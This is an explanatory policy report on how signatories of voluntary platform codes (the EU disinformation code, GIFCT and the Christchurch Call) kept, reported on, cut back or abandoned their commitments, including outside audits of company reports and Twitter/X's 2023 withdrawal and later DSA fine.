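# What happened to voluntary online platform codes when signatories found them costly

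## What the codes asked of companies and what signing meant

Between 2017 and 2022 the largest internet companies signed several voluntary codes on harmful online content. A voluntary code is a published set of promises with no legal penalty for refusing to sign or for leaving. Companies and organisations that sign one are called signatories. The best-known codes are the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which covers false or misleading information, and the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies against terrorist and violent extremist content. A related industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), has members who share tools for finding terrorist material. Some signatories later left, some dropped some of their promises, and others stayed. Developers of the most capable AI models have since made voluntary safety promises, so they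 may be able to learn from the platforms' record.

### The EU disinformation code

The EU code began with *Tackling online disinformation*, a policy paper of 26 April 2018 in which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, wrote that platforms had "so far failed to act proportionately". The Commission wanted an EU-wide code by July and measurable effects by October. It warned that if the results were unsatisfactory, it might propose further action, "including actions of a regulatory nature". It defined disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that is created and spread for profit or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. The definition excluded satire, reporting errors and openly partisan commentary. Most of what it covers is legal speech. *The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Chase, 2019) points out that this made direct regulation awkward,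 because a ban could violate the right to free expression.

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018, together with advertising bodies. Microsoft joined in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020 (European Commission, *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2022). The Commission counts 21 commitments in this first version, while Chase counts 15 measures in five groups: cutting off advertising money for disinformation, labelling political advertisements, acting against fake accounts and bots, giving users better tools, and helping researchers. Each company committed only to the measures it thought fitted its service. A "Sounding Board" of media, civil society groups, fact-checkers and academics followed the drafting and unanimously rejected the result, finding "no clear and meaningful commitments" and no means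 of enforcement. The Commission disagreed, but by December 2018 it was pressing the signatories for monthly reports until the European elections in May 2019.

After a 2020 assessment found important gaps, the European Commission issued guidance and the signatories rewrote the code. Thirty-four of them presented the new version on 16 June 2022. It is much longer, with 44 commitments and 128 measures by the Commission's count (the code's own website lists 43 commitments). A commitment is a broad promise, and a measure is one concrete action under it.

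A company could sign the 2022 text, now called the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, in good faith and still keep a good deal of control over its commitments. Each signatory fills in a subscription document, listing the measures it accepts and giving reasons for those it declines. It has six months to carry out the measures it has accepted and must report a month later. It may afterwards unsubscribe from measures that "cease to be relevant, pertinent and practicable", once it has explained the change and discussed it with the Task-force, a standing committee of signatories, regulators and EU bodies chaired by the Commission. To leave the code altogether, it notifies the Task-force. The commitments cover only services in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

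The code has had a formal place in EU law as a "code of conduct" since 1 July 2025, and it still takes new members. QuotaClimat, a French association concerned with climate information, joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*).

### GIFCT and the Christchurch Call

GIFCT is the oldest of the three. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced it on 26 June 2017. Its stated mission was to "substantially disrupt terrorists' ability to use the internet" while respecting human rights (Facebook, *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism to Hold First Meeting*, 2017). The companies already shared a database of hashes, short codes computed from an image, video or text that let a company recognise a copy without receiving the file. The founders set numerical targets: adding five companies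 to the database, reaching 50 companies with advice on good practice, and holding four workshops. GIFCT had more than 25 member companies by its 2023 annual report (GIFCT, 2024).

The Christchurch Call was a response to the attack of 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people in two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Christchurch Call*). Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, and Facebook removed it within minutes of learning about it. But in the following days users made more than 1.5 million attempts to share or upload the video on Facebook alone (Global Partners Digital, 2019). The copies reached far more people than the broadcast had, and no company could deal with them by monitoring only its own service.

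Two months later, on 15 May, New Zealand's prime minister Jacinda Ardern and France's president Emmanuel Macron launched the Call. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*, eight companies, 17 governments and the European Commission adopted it that day. The companies included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter.

Companies that join the Christchurch Call promise to take "transparent, specific measures" against the upload and spread of terrorist and violent extremist content, and "immediate, effective measures" on livestreaming. They also promise to report publicly on a regular basis, review algorithms that may lead users towards such content, and invest in GIFCT. Governments promise, among other things, to enforce existing law and counter the causes of extremism. The Call has no equivalent of the EU code's subscription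 document. It sets no deadlines, provides no reporting template and has no procedure for leaving. Signatories choose their own policies and technologies, as the Inquirer noted in *What is the ‘Christchurch Call’ against online extremism?*. By May 2024, 56 governments and 19 online service providers supported the Call, according to Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*.

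### Why companies signed

Companies seldom publish their real reasons for signing a code, so any account of their motives relies partly on inference from timing and circumstance. The circumstances suggest fairly strongly that governments influenced them. Chase calls the EU code a "government-initiated" instrument of self-regulation. The news site CDRinfo, in *GIFCT to Become an Independent Watchdog to Tackle Online Extremism* (2019), wrote that GIFCT came into being "under pressure from U.S. and European governments" after a series of deadly attacks. In announcing the first GIFCT workshop, Facebook welcomed the British home secretary and the acting US secretary of homeland security.

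A company under that kind of pressure may hope that a promise will take the place of a law. The Commission offered roughly that exchange in April 2018, when it agreed to let the platforms regulate themselves for the moment and return to the question later in the year, as Agence Europe reported in *In context of disinformation, Commission is giving platforms 'a chance'*. When TikTok signed in 2020, NDTV's *TikTok Joins EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation* described technology companies as trying to persuade Europe to back away from legislation. If that was the aim, it failed, since the EU adopted its law in October 2022. By then the signatories had rewritten the code so that it could be recognized under that law, which let them help draft a standard that regulators would later use. By 2022 this was probably a more realistic motive than avoiding regulation.

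Reputation mattered too, though it is hard to separate from political pressure. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook users' personal data for political campaigns. Chase notes that an expert group's report, published five days before the story broke, complimented the platforms on steps they had already taken, while the Commission's paper six weeks later attacked them. A public promise was clearly useful to a company facing such criticism. When TikTok signed, its head of government relations in Europe said the company was proud "to play our part".

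GIFCT also offers its members practical help. A video that one service removes can reappear on another within minutes, and a small company cannot build a library of known terrorist material by itself. GIFCT's *Who We Are* says the founders created the body to pool their best technology and methods. Founders have an interest in describing it that way, but the benefit is real enough, and a member that leaves may lose it. A company that signed only to hold off a law has nothing comparable to lose once the law exists.

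### Self-regulation, co-regulation and law

Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules. Under co-regulation, a law sets the general duty, companies and others work out the details in a code, and the regulator considers that code when judging whether a company has met the duty. Ordinary law applies whether or not a company signs up to it, and a company cannot withdraw from it.

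The line between self-regulation and co-regulation is less clear in practice. The EU's 2018 code was formally self-regulation, but the Commission demanded reports and kept open the option of legislating. The 2022 version began the same way. Signatories chose their own commitments, and the Commission stated that it did not endorse the text, although it thought the code as a whole met its expectations. Recognition in 2025 made the code co-regulatory. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025) describes codes of this type as formally voluntary but capable of "de facto legal consequences". GIFCT and the Christchurch Call have stayed outside any such legal framework.

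The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties have applied since August 2023, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025). Car's *Fact-checking and content moderation* (2025) explains that these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including illegal content, disinformation and harm to elections or public health. They must then adjust their services to reduce those risks, undergo independent audits, and give regulators and approved researchers access to data. The DSA does not oblige them to monitor everything that users post. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The grounds for a fine, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, include intentional or negligent infringement of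 the DSA itself, but breaking a promise in a voluntary code is not a separate ground. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned the company's verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, as IAPP reported in *European Commission fines X 120M euros for DSA violations*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2017 | Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announce GIFCT |
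| 26 April 2018 | The Commission calls for a disinformation code |
| October 2018 | The first companies sign the EU code |
| 15 May 2019 | Governments and companies adopt the Christchurch Call |
| 16 June 2022 | Thirty-four signatories present the rewritten EU code |
| 19 October 2022 | The EU adopts the DSA |
| May 2023 | Twitter, soon to be renamed X, leaves the EU code |
| August 2023 | The DSA's duties begin for the largest services |
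| January 2025 | Google and LinkedIn decline the EU code's fact-checking commitments |
| 1 July 2025 | The EU code becomes a code of conduct under the DSA |

### What a signature could cost

Most of the burden of a code comes after signing, most obviously in staff and money. Before the 2019 European elections, Facebook, Google and Twitter had to check who was buying political ads and build searchable archives of the ads for every EU country. Chase reports that Google received 676 applications from political advertisers and had verified 174 by the end of May. Twitter had certified 27. The 2022 code goes further, with fact-checking in all EU countries and languages and fair payment for the fact-checkers. The companies on GIFCT's board have provided its operating budget.

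Lost revenue is harder to measure. In the first months of 2019, Google acted against 131,621 advertising accounts in the EU for misrepresentation, and Facebook acted against about 1.2 million advertisements for various policy breaches. These figures don't show how much income the companies lost, and Chase notes that they took such steps partly for their own wider interests. Political advertising, at least, was a small business. The advertisers that Google verified brought in €3.9 million. Platforms probably risk losing more by changing what they show their users. The Commission argued in 2018 that platforms profit from the time people spend on them and that sensational content holds attention. If that is right, keeping a promise to make disinformation less visible reduces income from their main business, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

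Disclosure is a further burden on companies because critics and competitors can use the figures they publish. In February 2019 the Commission was already "deeply concerned" that the platforms had not identified metrics for tracking their progress. The Christchurch Call's request for reporting on algorithms explicitly excludes anything that would compromise trade secrets.

Legal exposure was slight while the codes stood apart from the law. It grows when a regulator or auditor can check a company's conduct against its written promise, and each additional measure the company accepts is then another it can fail to carry out. Political exposure depends less on the text of a code. Someone will always think a company that pays fact-checkers or removes posts has taken a side, and Car records the common complaint that fact-checking amounts to censorship. Political exposure can rise sharply after a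 change of government even if the code and the company's conduct under it stay the same.

### Exit, cutback, non-performance and performance

A signatory that finds a promise costly can end its signature or membership (exit), stay but formally drop some of its promises (cutback), keep the promise on paper without carrying it out (non-performance), or carry it out (performance).

Outsiders can see exits and cutbacks more easily than non-performance. A company leaving the EU code must notify the Task-force, and a cutback appears in the revised subscription document. Non-performance leaves no such record, so someone has to look for it, usually with data that the company controls. Counting only departures will therefore tend to make a code look healthier than it is. Some borderline cases do not count as cutbacks. A company that declines a measure on the day it signs has not cut anything back,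 and neither has one that ends a programme in the United States but continues it in Europe, because the EU code never covered the American service.

A company's performance of its commitments does not show how much harm remains. After the 2019 elections the Commission concluded that the platforms' actions had probably helped to limit disinformation campaigns. But it also cited research by the campaign group Avaaz and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which had found more than 600 Facebook groups and pages in six countries that spread disinformation and hate speech or used fake profiles to boost parties. These groups and pages had drawn 763 million views.

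## How the EU disinformation code worked and what outside checks found

Outsiders can tell whether a company kept its promises under the EU code by comparing the promises with the company's report, and the report with what other people saw the company do. The 2018 code made both comparisons difficult. Signatories rewrote it in 2022, adding standard questions, figures for each country and a public archive of reports, which gave researchers and fact-checkers information they could check.

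### What the 2018 code lacked

Each signatory of the 2018 code reported on its own work once a year and promised to choose an independent organisation to review the report. The code lacked proper performance indicators, as Digital Watch's *EU Commission assesses effectiveness of Code of Practice on Disinformation* notes, so companies largely decided for themselves what to count.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) covers the code's first twelve months. Commission staff compared the companies' reports with a review by ERGA, the group of EU national media regulators, a consultancy's study, and the Commission's own report on the 2019 European elections. They found real gains. For example, Facebook disclosed that it had shown about 444,000 political advertisements in the EU between March and September 2019, for about €31.5 million. Before the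 code, outsiders had no comparable archive they could use to calculate such a figure.

Other figures were much less useful. Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but companies gave such figures for the whole world, so the Commission could not tell what had happened in the EU. ERGA found that many of the tools companies described had been developed or launched for the United States and not yet adapted or translated for Europe. It also found that Facebook had kept its promise to label political advertisements, but the "Paid for by" label disappeared when a user shared one, so many people could still see the advertisements without it.

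Platforms can use fact-checkers' findings to label false posts, show them to fewer people or remove them. In 2020 the European Commission found that cooperation with fact-checkers varied considerably between platforms and between countries, as did the platforms' treatment of posts that fact-checkers had found false. Companies chose which fact-checking organisations to make agreements with. The Commission wanted fact-checking in every member state and language, and wanted companies to consider open arrangements that any qualified organisation could join.

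The assessment sorted the code's faults into four groups: uneven application, unclear definitions, gaps in coverage, and the limits of self-regulation. Better drafting could help with the definitions and gaps, but it could do less about companies that applied their own promises unevenly and faced no consequences. Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president responsible, seems to have reached the same conclusion, saying in a statement reproduced by EU Neighbours South that "the time has come to go beyond self-regulatory measures." The consultants' *Study for the Assessment of the Implementation of the Code of Practice* (2020) was more favourable and concluded that the code had produced positive results. Both judgements can be true, because the code had started from almost nothing in 2018.

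### Following one promise through the 2022 code

The 2022 code attaches reporting duties to most of its measures. Companies must answer questions in writing ("qualitative reporting elements") and supply figures ("service level indicators"). Four of the code's 44 commitments are in the chapter on fact-checking. Platforms promise to cooperate with fact-checkers across the EU on fair and financially sustainable terms (Commitment 30), to use the fact-checkers' work on their services in all member states and languages (Commitment 31), and to give fact-checkers information about the effect of that work (Commitment 32). Commitment 33 sets standards for the fact-checking organisations that have signed. *The Code* (2025), the current text on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's website, keeps the wording of these commitments.

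A company starts by filling in a subscription document. The one TikTok (2025) completed is a checklist, with a yes or no beside each measure and a space under each commitment for explaining a refusal. Under the commitment against misleading advertisements, TikTok answered yes to all four measures and left the space blank. *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022) recognises one reason for declining a measure, that it is "not relevant or pertinent" to the company's services, and the company judges this for itself. The 2022 preamble covers adding measures later but not dropping them. The 2025 revision added an explicit option to unsubscribe, and several of the largest signatories dropped measures that January.

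A company must report on each measure it accepts. Under Measure 30.1, it must explain its agreements with fact-checkers, name the organisations (unless one of them fears retribution) and state what resources it devotes to each country. It must also give the number of agreements and the countries and languages they cover. For Commitment 31, it reports figures such as how many fact-checking articles it used and how many posts fact-checkers reviewed. It must also estimate the effect, for instance by counting the posts it labelled, and add background figures to show whether the count is large or small. For Commitment 32, it describes the tools it offers to fact-checkers and gives figures on their use.

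The very large platforms report every six months, and other signatories once a year. Signatories publish their reports in the Transparency Centre, a public website that they finance. They also promise to post policy changes there within 30 days. In principle, a fact-checker in Greece could look up how many agreements a platform has in the country, compare it with the number in the previous report and ask about any difference.

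Fact-checkers can request changes to the reporting through the Task-force, where several fact-checking organisations sit alongside the platforms as signatories of the code. It meets at least every six months, agrees the reporting template and gives guidance on the figures that companies should provide about their fact-checking agreements. It decides by consensus, which gives the companies a say in how outsiders measure them and presumably lets a platform block a change it dislikes.

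Two other commitments in the 2022 code would have made the system less dependent on the companies' own accounts. In Commitment 41, the signatories agreed to publish "structural indicators" within nine months, showing whether disinformation was becoming less common on each service and across the EU. In Commitment 44, the very large platforms agreed to pay for independent audits of their compliance. The 2025 text omits Commitment 44, which is why the code's website now lists 43 commitments. Audits under the DSA have replaced it, but they could cover the code only from 1 July 2025. For the first three years, anyone who wanted an independent check on the reports had to rely on researchers and fact-checkers.

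### The first reports

In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) examined the first reports under the new code, 859 pages that Google, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had published in early 2023. Two coders independently scored the answers on each measure as 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). They also recorded whether any required text or figures were missing. The lead authors settled disagreements.

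Google averaged 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0 and Microsoft 1.9. Twitter, which left the code a few months later, filed a largely empty report and scored 1.0. Excluding Twitter, the reports lacked some of the written information for 49% of the measures and some of the figures for 58%. These percentages probably make the reports look worse than they were, because the coders marked an answer incomplete if a single relevant aspect was missing. The average scores suggest that four of the five companies did a mediocre job of reporting but did try.

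Fact-checking was one of the weaker areas, with an average of 1.7. Signatories gave incomplete written information for 63% of the measures and incomplete figures for 72%, although Twitter's report probably makes these results worse. Google described its contributions to two funds that support fact-checkers but did not give the number of agreements in each country and language. One of the funds also pays for other kinds of work, and Google combined its support for fact-checkers worldwide with its support for those in the EU, so readers could not work out how much had reached European fact-checkers. Microsoft wrote that LinkedIn had "pilot fact-checking arrangements" with two news agencies but did not say whether the agencies worked on the EU, how LinkedIn would cover every member state or what it paid.

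In its report, Meta wrote "we know this program is working" about its labels for posts that fact-checkers had found false, but it offered little evidence. The code calls for signatories to design such labels in line with current science. Meta answered that it worked closely with fact-checkers and experts.

Some of the figures that companies did give were hard to believe. TikTok put fake accounts at 0.0067% of its monthly active users, while Meta estimated about 5% on its own platforms. Microsoft counted the fake accounts that had followed someone on LinkedIn and presented this as a measure of fake followers, although one fake account can follow hundreds of people. Mündges and Park did not have the data to correct either figure, so they could only show that the methods were unsound or that the result was implausible.

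Their study assesses reports, which may make a company's work look better or worse than it is. Poor reporting is still a failure to meet the code, because Commitment 40 calls for regular reports with figures for each member state, but it is less serious than failing to work with fact-checkers at all. The companies could also fairly point out that these were their first reports, which, according to the code, "may require improvements".

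### The reports for 2024

In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) reviewed the companies' reports for January to June 2024 on behalf of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. They covered eight commitments and four companies, as Twitter had left the code. Two reviewers assessed each service against a checklist, compared the company's claims with other sources where possible, and rated compliance as low, partial or high.

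Botan and Meyer rated Google "high" for cooperating with fact-checkers and for using their work. Google had described how fact-checks appeared in Search and on YouTube and had reported some experiments on their effect. Meta and TikTok were rated "partial" on both commitments and Microsoft "low". On giving information to fact-checkers, TikTok was rated "partial" and the other companies "low". Botan and Meyer also complained that companies did not explain how they paid fact-checkers. Because they used a different scale from Mündges and Park and looked at fewer commitments, comparing the two studies cannot show whether reporting had improved. Botan and Meyer's tables are also sometimes inconsistent, with TikTok's work on media literacy rated "high" in the summary and "partial" in the detailed chapter.

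*The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), an association of more than 60 fact-checking organisations, reviews the reports for the second half of 2024. It is more useful on conduct because the network's members deal with the platforms and can recognise misleading descriptions of their own work. An earlier YouTube report had listed agreements with "EU-based fact-checking organisations" that worked in countries such as Myanmar, Brazil and Indonesia. Microsoft had cited a single agreement with the news agency AFP 41 times, treating a subscription to AFP's fact-checking service as a fact-checking programme for most of Europe.

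According to the EFCSN, YouTube "never took any real steps" towards keeping its fact-checking commitments, yet EDMO's reviewers had rated Google "high" for the preceding six months. The assessments differed partly because EDMO's reviewers gave Google a single rating for YouTube and Google Search. Search did display fact-checks next to its results, and Google reported more than 120 million such displays in the EU every six months. The two groups were probably also assessing different things. EDMO's reviewers rewarded a clear account that included some test results, whereas the fact-checkers wanted to know what YouTube did with their work.

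Google's next report, covering July to December 2024, was worse. The company withdrew from the fact-checking commitments in January 2025 and wrote only "not subscribed" in that chapter, although it had still been a signatory to most of those measures during the reporting period. This is one of the clearest cases of non-performance under the code, since a company cannot retroactively cancel six months of reporting duties.

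LinkedIn's case is less clear. In its first report, Microsoft said fact-checkers had reviewed 252 items for LinkedIn. The number was 146 in a later report and 106 in the second half of 2024. The last figure looks tiny for a service that then had about 52 million logged-in users a month in the EU, but the code sets no target for how many posts a platform should send to fact-checkers. Microsoft could argue that a professional network attracts less disinformation, and Botan and Meyer accept that readers should take the lower risk of Microsoft's services into account. But nothing in the reports suggests that the risk on LinkedIn had fallen by more than half in two years, as the number of reviewed items had.

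### What fact-checkers experienced

Fact-checkers can say whether a platform answers their messages, pays them reliably and tells them what happened to their work. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared company reports with a survey of 41 fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. Most held senior posts, and together they assessed 50 agreements with platforms: 36 with Facebook or Instagram, six with Google's services, four with TikTok, four with Microsoft's search engine Bing and none with LinkedIn.

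The table sets Botan and Meyer's ratings of the companies' reports beside the survey results in Botan.

| Company | Cooperation (30) | Use of fact-checks (31) | Information (32) | Agreements in the survey | Fact-checkers' overall experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Partial | Partial | Low | 36 | Good to fair |
| Google | High | High | Low | 6 | Good to fair |
| TikTok | Partial | Partial | Partial | 4 | Poor |
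| Microsoft | Low | Low | Low | 4 | Fair to poor |

Fact-checkers viewed Meta more favourably than the reviewers did. One respondent called its programme "outstanding among the platforms" but complained that yearly contracts made it hard to keep a team together. The EFCSN also considered the programme the best in many respects. Meta lists partnerships with 29 organisations covering every member state except Malta, and it lets them choose which posts to check, except those by politicians. The reviewers gave both Meta and TikTok a "partial" rating on cooperation, but TikTok's partners were much less happy. Their work supports TikTok's moderators, and users do not normally see their findings. The quality of a company's report is therefore a poor guide to how it treats its partners.

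Respondents said of every platform that they rarely learned whether a fact-check had led to a label or had reduced the number of people who saw a post. Commitment 32 is meant to provide this information, and the survey's findings on this point match those of the reviews of company reports. Botan concludes that cooperation is largely "performative", meaning that companies keep up the partnerships for show. That goes further than the evidence on Meta, whose partners described a working programme with poor feedback, but it fits Microsoft and YouTube better.

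The survey is smaller than the number 50 suggests. Facebook and Instagram have 18 agreements each, and these are probably the same 18 organisations counted twice, since Meta runs one programme for both. TikTok's poor rating rests on four agreements, and summaries of those answers differ. Botan and Meyer describe the experience with TikTok as ranging from "very poor" to "fair", but Botan alone describes it as ranging from "poor" to "very poor". Belgium and France each had about seven to nine respondents, while some countries had only one. LinkedIn has a zero because no one in the survey had an agreement with the company, but it did use a fact-checker, Reuters, which covered 21 languages.

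The timing may also have affected the answers. EDMO collected them between December 2024 and February 2025, and in January Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Some respondents may have rated Meta lower out of alarm, while others may have praised the programme because they hoped to keep it in Europe.

### How independent the checks were

These four studies are not fully independent of each other. Botan's 2026 article and the EDMO review share an author and report identical survey figures for fact-checking, including the number of agreements with each platform. The 2026 article also reuses most of the earlier assessment of company reports, with one unexplained change: it lowers Google's rating from "high" to "partial" on both cooperation and use of fact-checks, although the notes beside the ratings are nearly the same. Mündges and Park thank Trisha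 Meyer, who co-wrote the EDMO review, for help with their study, and Park works for EDMO.

Some of the assessors also have a stake in the outcome. EDMO sits on the Task-force, and the code gives it a part in monitoring. The EFCSN is a signatory, and Google has already financed one of its projects. It asks for "fair compensation", meaning money for its members, so it has a reason to find that platforms do too little. But its members may also avoid criticising the platforms that pay them, because they could lose their contracts. Meta, by far the largest partner in the survey, received the warmest reviews.

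Anyone can check the main findings in the companies' own reports, so none of this is a good reason to dismiss them. Google wrote "not subscribed", and Microsoft published the figures 252, 146 and 106. Summary ratings such as "partial" or "very poor" deserve more caution because they depend on the judgement of a few people. Small differences between companies also deserve more caution.

### Why poor reports went uncorrected

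Companies assessed themselves and chose many of the methods. Two platforms could therefore answer the same question about fake accounts with figures that differed by a factor of several hundred, and neither had to change its method. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation provides for regular reviews of the template and the indicators, but these take place in the Task-force, where the companies have a seat and decisions need everyone's agreement.

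Missing country figures were a particular problem for fact-checking. A false story often spreads in one language, and an agreement with an organisation in Madrid does little for users in Budapest. The 2022 code therefore requires figures for each member state. But Mündges and Park found that in the 2023 reports, data on manipulation such as fake accounts and fake followers were absent, flawed or not broken down by country for 94% of the relevant measures. Later, according to the EFCSN, TikTok usually named either its fact-checking partners or the countries it covered, but rarely showed which partner covered which country. Some figures were broken down by member state, such as TikTok's on researchers' applications for its data, so companies evidently could produce such breakdowns when they wanted to.

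A company that filed a bad report faced no penalty under the code, which has no procedure for removing a signatory. Twitter's nearly empty report received a bad score in an academic journal. Publicity was the main sanction, and it had never been very strong. The consultants who studied the 2018 code had already warned that the code was too little known to put enough pressure on platforms over advertising.

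Public criticism could even make reports less informative. After the EFCSN objected to Microsoft's use of the AFP agreement, Bing's next report named no fact-checking organisation. Microsoft said only that Bing had "entered agreements with independent organizations" to improve its language coverage, without saying how many, so outsiders could not test this claim as they could the earlier one. The EFCSN thinks its criticism probably caused the change.

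The Commission had stronger powers outside the code. In 2024 it opened formal proceedings against Meta under the DSA, partly over its handling of disinformation campaigns and deceptive advertisements. Mündges and Park suggest that monitoring under the code could help such investigations by showing where a platform falls short. But any fine would be for breaking the law, not for filing a poor report.

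The structural indicators might have shown whether the code made a difference to the public, but the working group responsible produced no workable proposal in time. The company TrustLab ran a pilot in three countries, searching platforms for keywords linked to disinformation and measuring what share of the results was false or misleading. A pilot in three countries cannot show whether the code reduced disinformation across the EU. Mündges and Park also thought the pilot too limited, and pointed out that most people see posts in a personalised feed rather than by searching for them. They considered the commitment on indicators unfulfilled. The European Commission says that a first set of indicators has been published, so it may disagree with them about what counts as an indicator.

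### What the reports made public

Despite their faults, the reports contain figures that outsiders could hardly have obtained otherwise. Facebook reported that in the second half of 2024 it used about 150,000 fact-checking articles to label more than 27 million pieces of content in the EU, or roughly 180 labels per article. Instagram used 43,000 articles to apply 2.2 million labels, or about 50 per article. The EFCSN suspects that Instagram's ratio is lower because images and videos are harder to match automatically than text. These figures show how far one fact-check can reach, which depends on systems that only Meta can observe.

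The companies also published data on how users respond to warnings. Facebook users abandoned 47% of their attempts to share a post after a warning that fact-checkers had found it false or misleading, and Instagram users abandoned 46%. TikTok reported that about 32% of users gave up on sharing a video after a warning that its content was unverified. These figures do not prove that the fact-checks changed people's minds, because some users would drop a post after any interruption and the companies did not publish a comparison with a neutral message. They are still much more informative than Meta's assurance in 2023 that its programme was working.

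Much of the criticism depends on the same disclosures. Outsiders know that fact-checkers were reviewing fewer and fewer LinkedIn posts only because Microsoft reported it, and they could find TikTok's estimate of fake accounts implausible only because TikTok had published it. One fact-checker in Botan's survey wanted to know what effect their own work had, but found that "the only data available is in the transparency reports" and had no way to verify it.

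## Twitter's withdrawal from the EU code in 2023

Twitter signed the first EU code in 2018 and the rewritten one in June 2022. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company on 27 October 2022 and dismissed about half the staff within days. He also rolled back many of its moderation policies, a move the German broadcaster DW (2023) described as part of an effort to make the platform profitable.

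In February 2023, signatories published their first reports under the code's new text. Krukowska (2023), in *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*, reported that Twitter was the only major platform that did not send a complete one. The Commission complained that Twitter's report was short of data and contained no commitment to give fact-checkers a larger role. Twitter was also the only large technology company under Australia's own industry code to publish no figures on the local content it had removed, according to How (2023), in *Twitter withholding Australian disinformation data*. Twitter said in its Australian report that it had "embarked on transformational change" in the last quarter of 2022.

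By 25 May 2023, rumours were circulating that Twitter would leave the EU code. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, confirmed them the next day in a tweet, reproduced in *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Hendrix, 2023). "You can run but you can't hide," Breton wrote, adding that fighting disinformation would be a legal obligation under the DSA from 25 August. Twitter made no announcement and did not answer the press, according to Silicon UK's *Twitter Quits EU Code Of Practice On Disinformation*. Three days later, it had still not commented on the withdrawal or confirmed it (Euronews, 2023). Věra Jourová insisted that the code "remains strong" and arranged to meet the other signatories in June.

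### What is known about the motive

Twitter gave no public reason for leaving, so every account of its motive is an inference. The documented sequence is a new owner, deep staff cuts, looser moderation, a nearly empty report, and then withdrawal.

Saving money is one plausible motive. The code's reports took a good deal of work, and Twitter had just lost many of the people who might have compiled them. But Musk also objected to much of the moderation in the code, and the February report contained no information on fact-checking, so he may have wanted to leave even if membership had been free. The evidence can't separate these explanations because Musk cut costs and changed policies in the same few months.

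Twitter's owner and the state of its staff explain its withdrawal better than the approaching law does. The Commission had designated Twitter as a very large platform in April 2023, and a company about to face legal duties might see little point in keeping a voluntary promise on the same subject. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok faced the same law on the same date, and all of them stayed in the code.

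Later events don't settle why Twitter left the code either. The company, renamed X in July 2023, has also left GIFCT and sued advertisers over a voluntary scheme of their own, but it remains in the EU's separate code on hate speech. So it probably had no general rule against voluntary codes, and it would be risky to assume that it already held the attitude behind the lawsuit in May 2023.

### What leaving cost

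The code contained no penalty for leaving. Twitter faced some public criticism but no longer had to write the reports. It also gave up its seat on the Task-force, and with it a say in how outsiders would measure the company.

X's withdrawal put it at a further disadvantage from July 2025, when the code gained its formal place under the DSA. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) explains that signatories can now cite their adherence as evidence that they have taken suitable measures against disinformation. X gave up this useful argument by leaving, although adherence would not have discharged its own duties under the law.

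The large costs came from the DSA itself. On 18 December 2023, nearly four months after the law's duties began to apply to X, the Commission opened formal proceedings against the company. It sent X preliminary findings in July 2024. The €120 million fine followed on 5 December 2025. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) gives three grounds, and Agence Europe reported how much of the fine belongs to each:

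| Ground | Amount | What the Commission found |
|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmark | €45 million | Anyone can buy the badge that once marked a verified account, which deceives users and exposes them to scams |
| Researchers' access to data | €40 million | X put obstacles in the way of researchers seeking public data |
| Advertising archive | €35 million | Entries lack the advertisement's content and topic, and the name of whoever paid for it |

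X was fined for breaching the DSA, not for leaving the code. It would have had the same legal duties on all three grounds if it had remained a signatory. Two of the grounds overlap with the code's promises on political advertising and researchers' access to data. X would have gone some way towards meeting the legal duties behind €75 million of the fine if it had kept those promises in full, but not if it had merely stayed in the code and filed more empty reports.

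Leaving the code may still have drawn the Commission's attention. X was the first company to face formal proceedings under the DSA, and Breton had announced in May that his teams would be "ready for enforcement". X's conduct, especially the sale of verification badges, gave the Commission plenty of reason to act anyway, though, and in 2024 it opened proceedings against Meta, which was still a signatory. The DSA's preamble allows the Commission to consider an unexplained refusal to join a recognised code when judging whether a platform has broken the law. But the disinformation code did not have that status until two years after Twitter left, and the refusal is not among the three grounds.

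When the Commission announced the fine, an EU official quoted by Polskie Radio said that the decision concerned transparency and that separate investigations were continuing into illegal content and information manipulation, the issue closest to the code's subject. The official added that the Commission had based the amount on the severity of the breaches, not on a share of the maximum fine. The decision gave X 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

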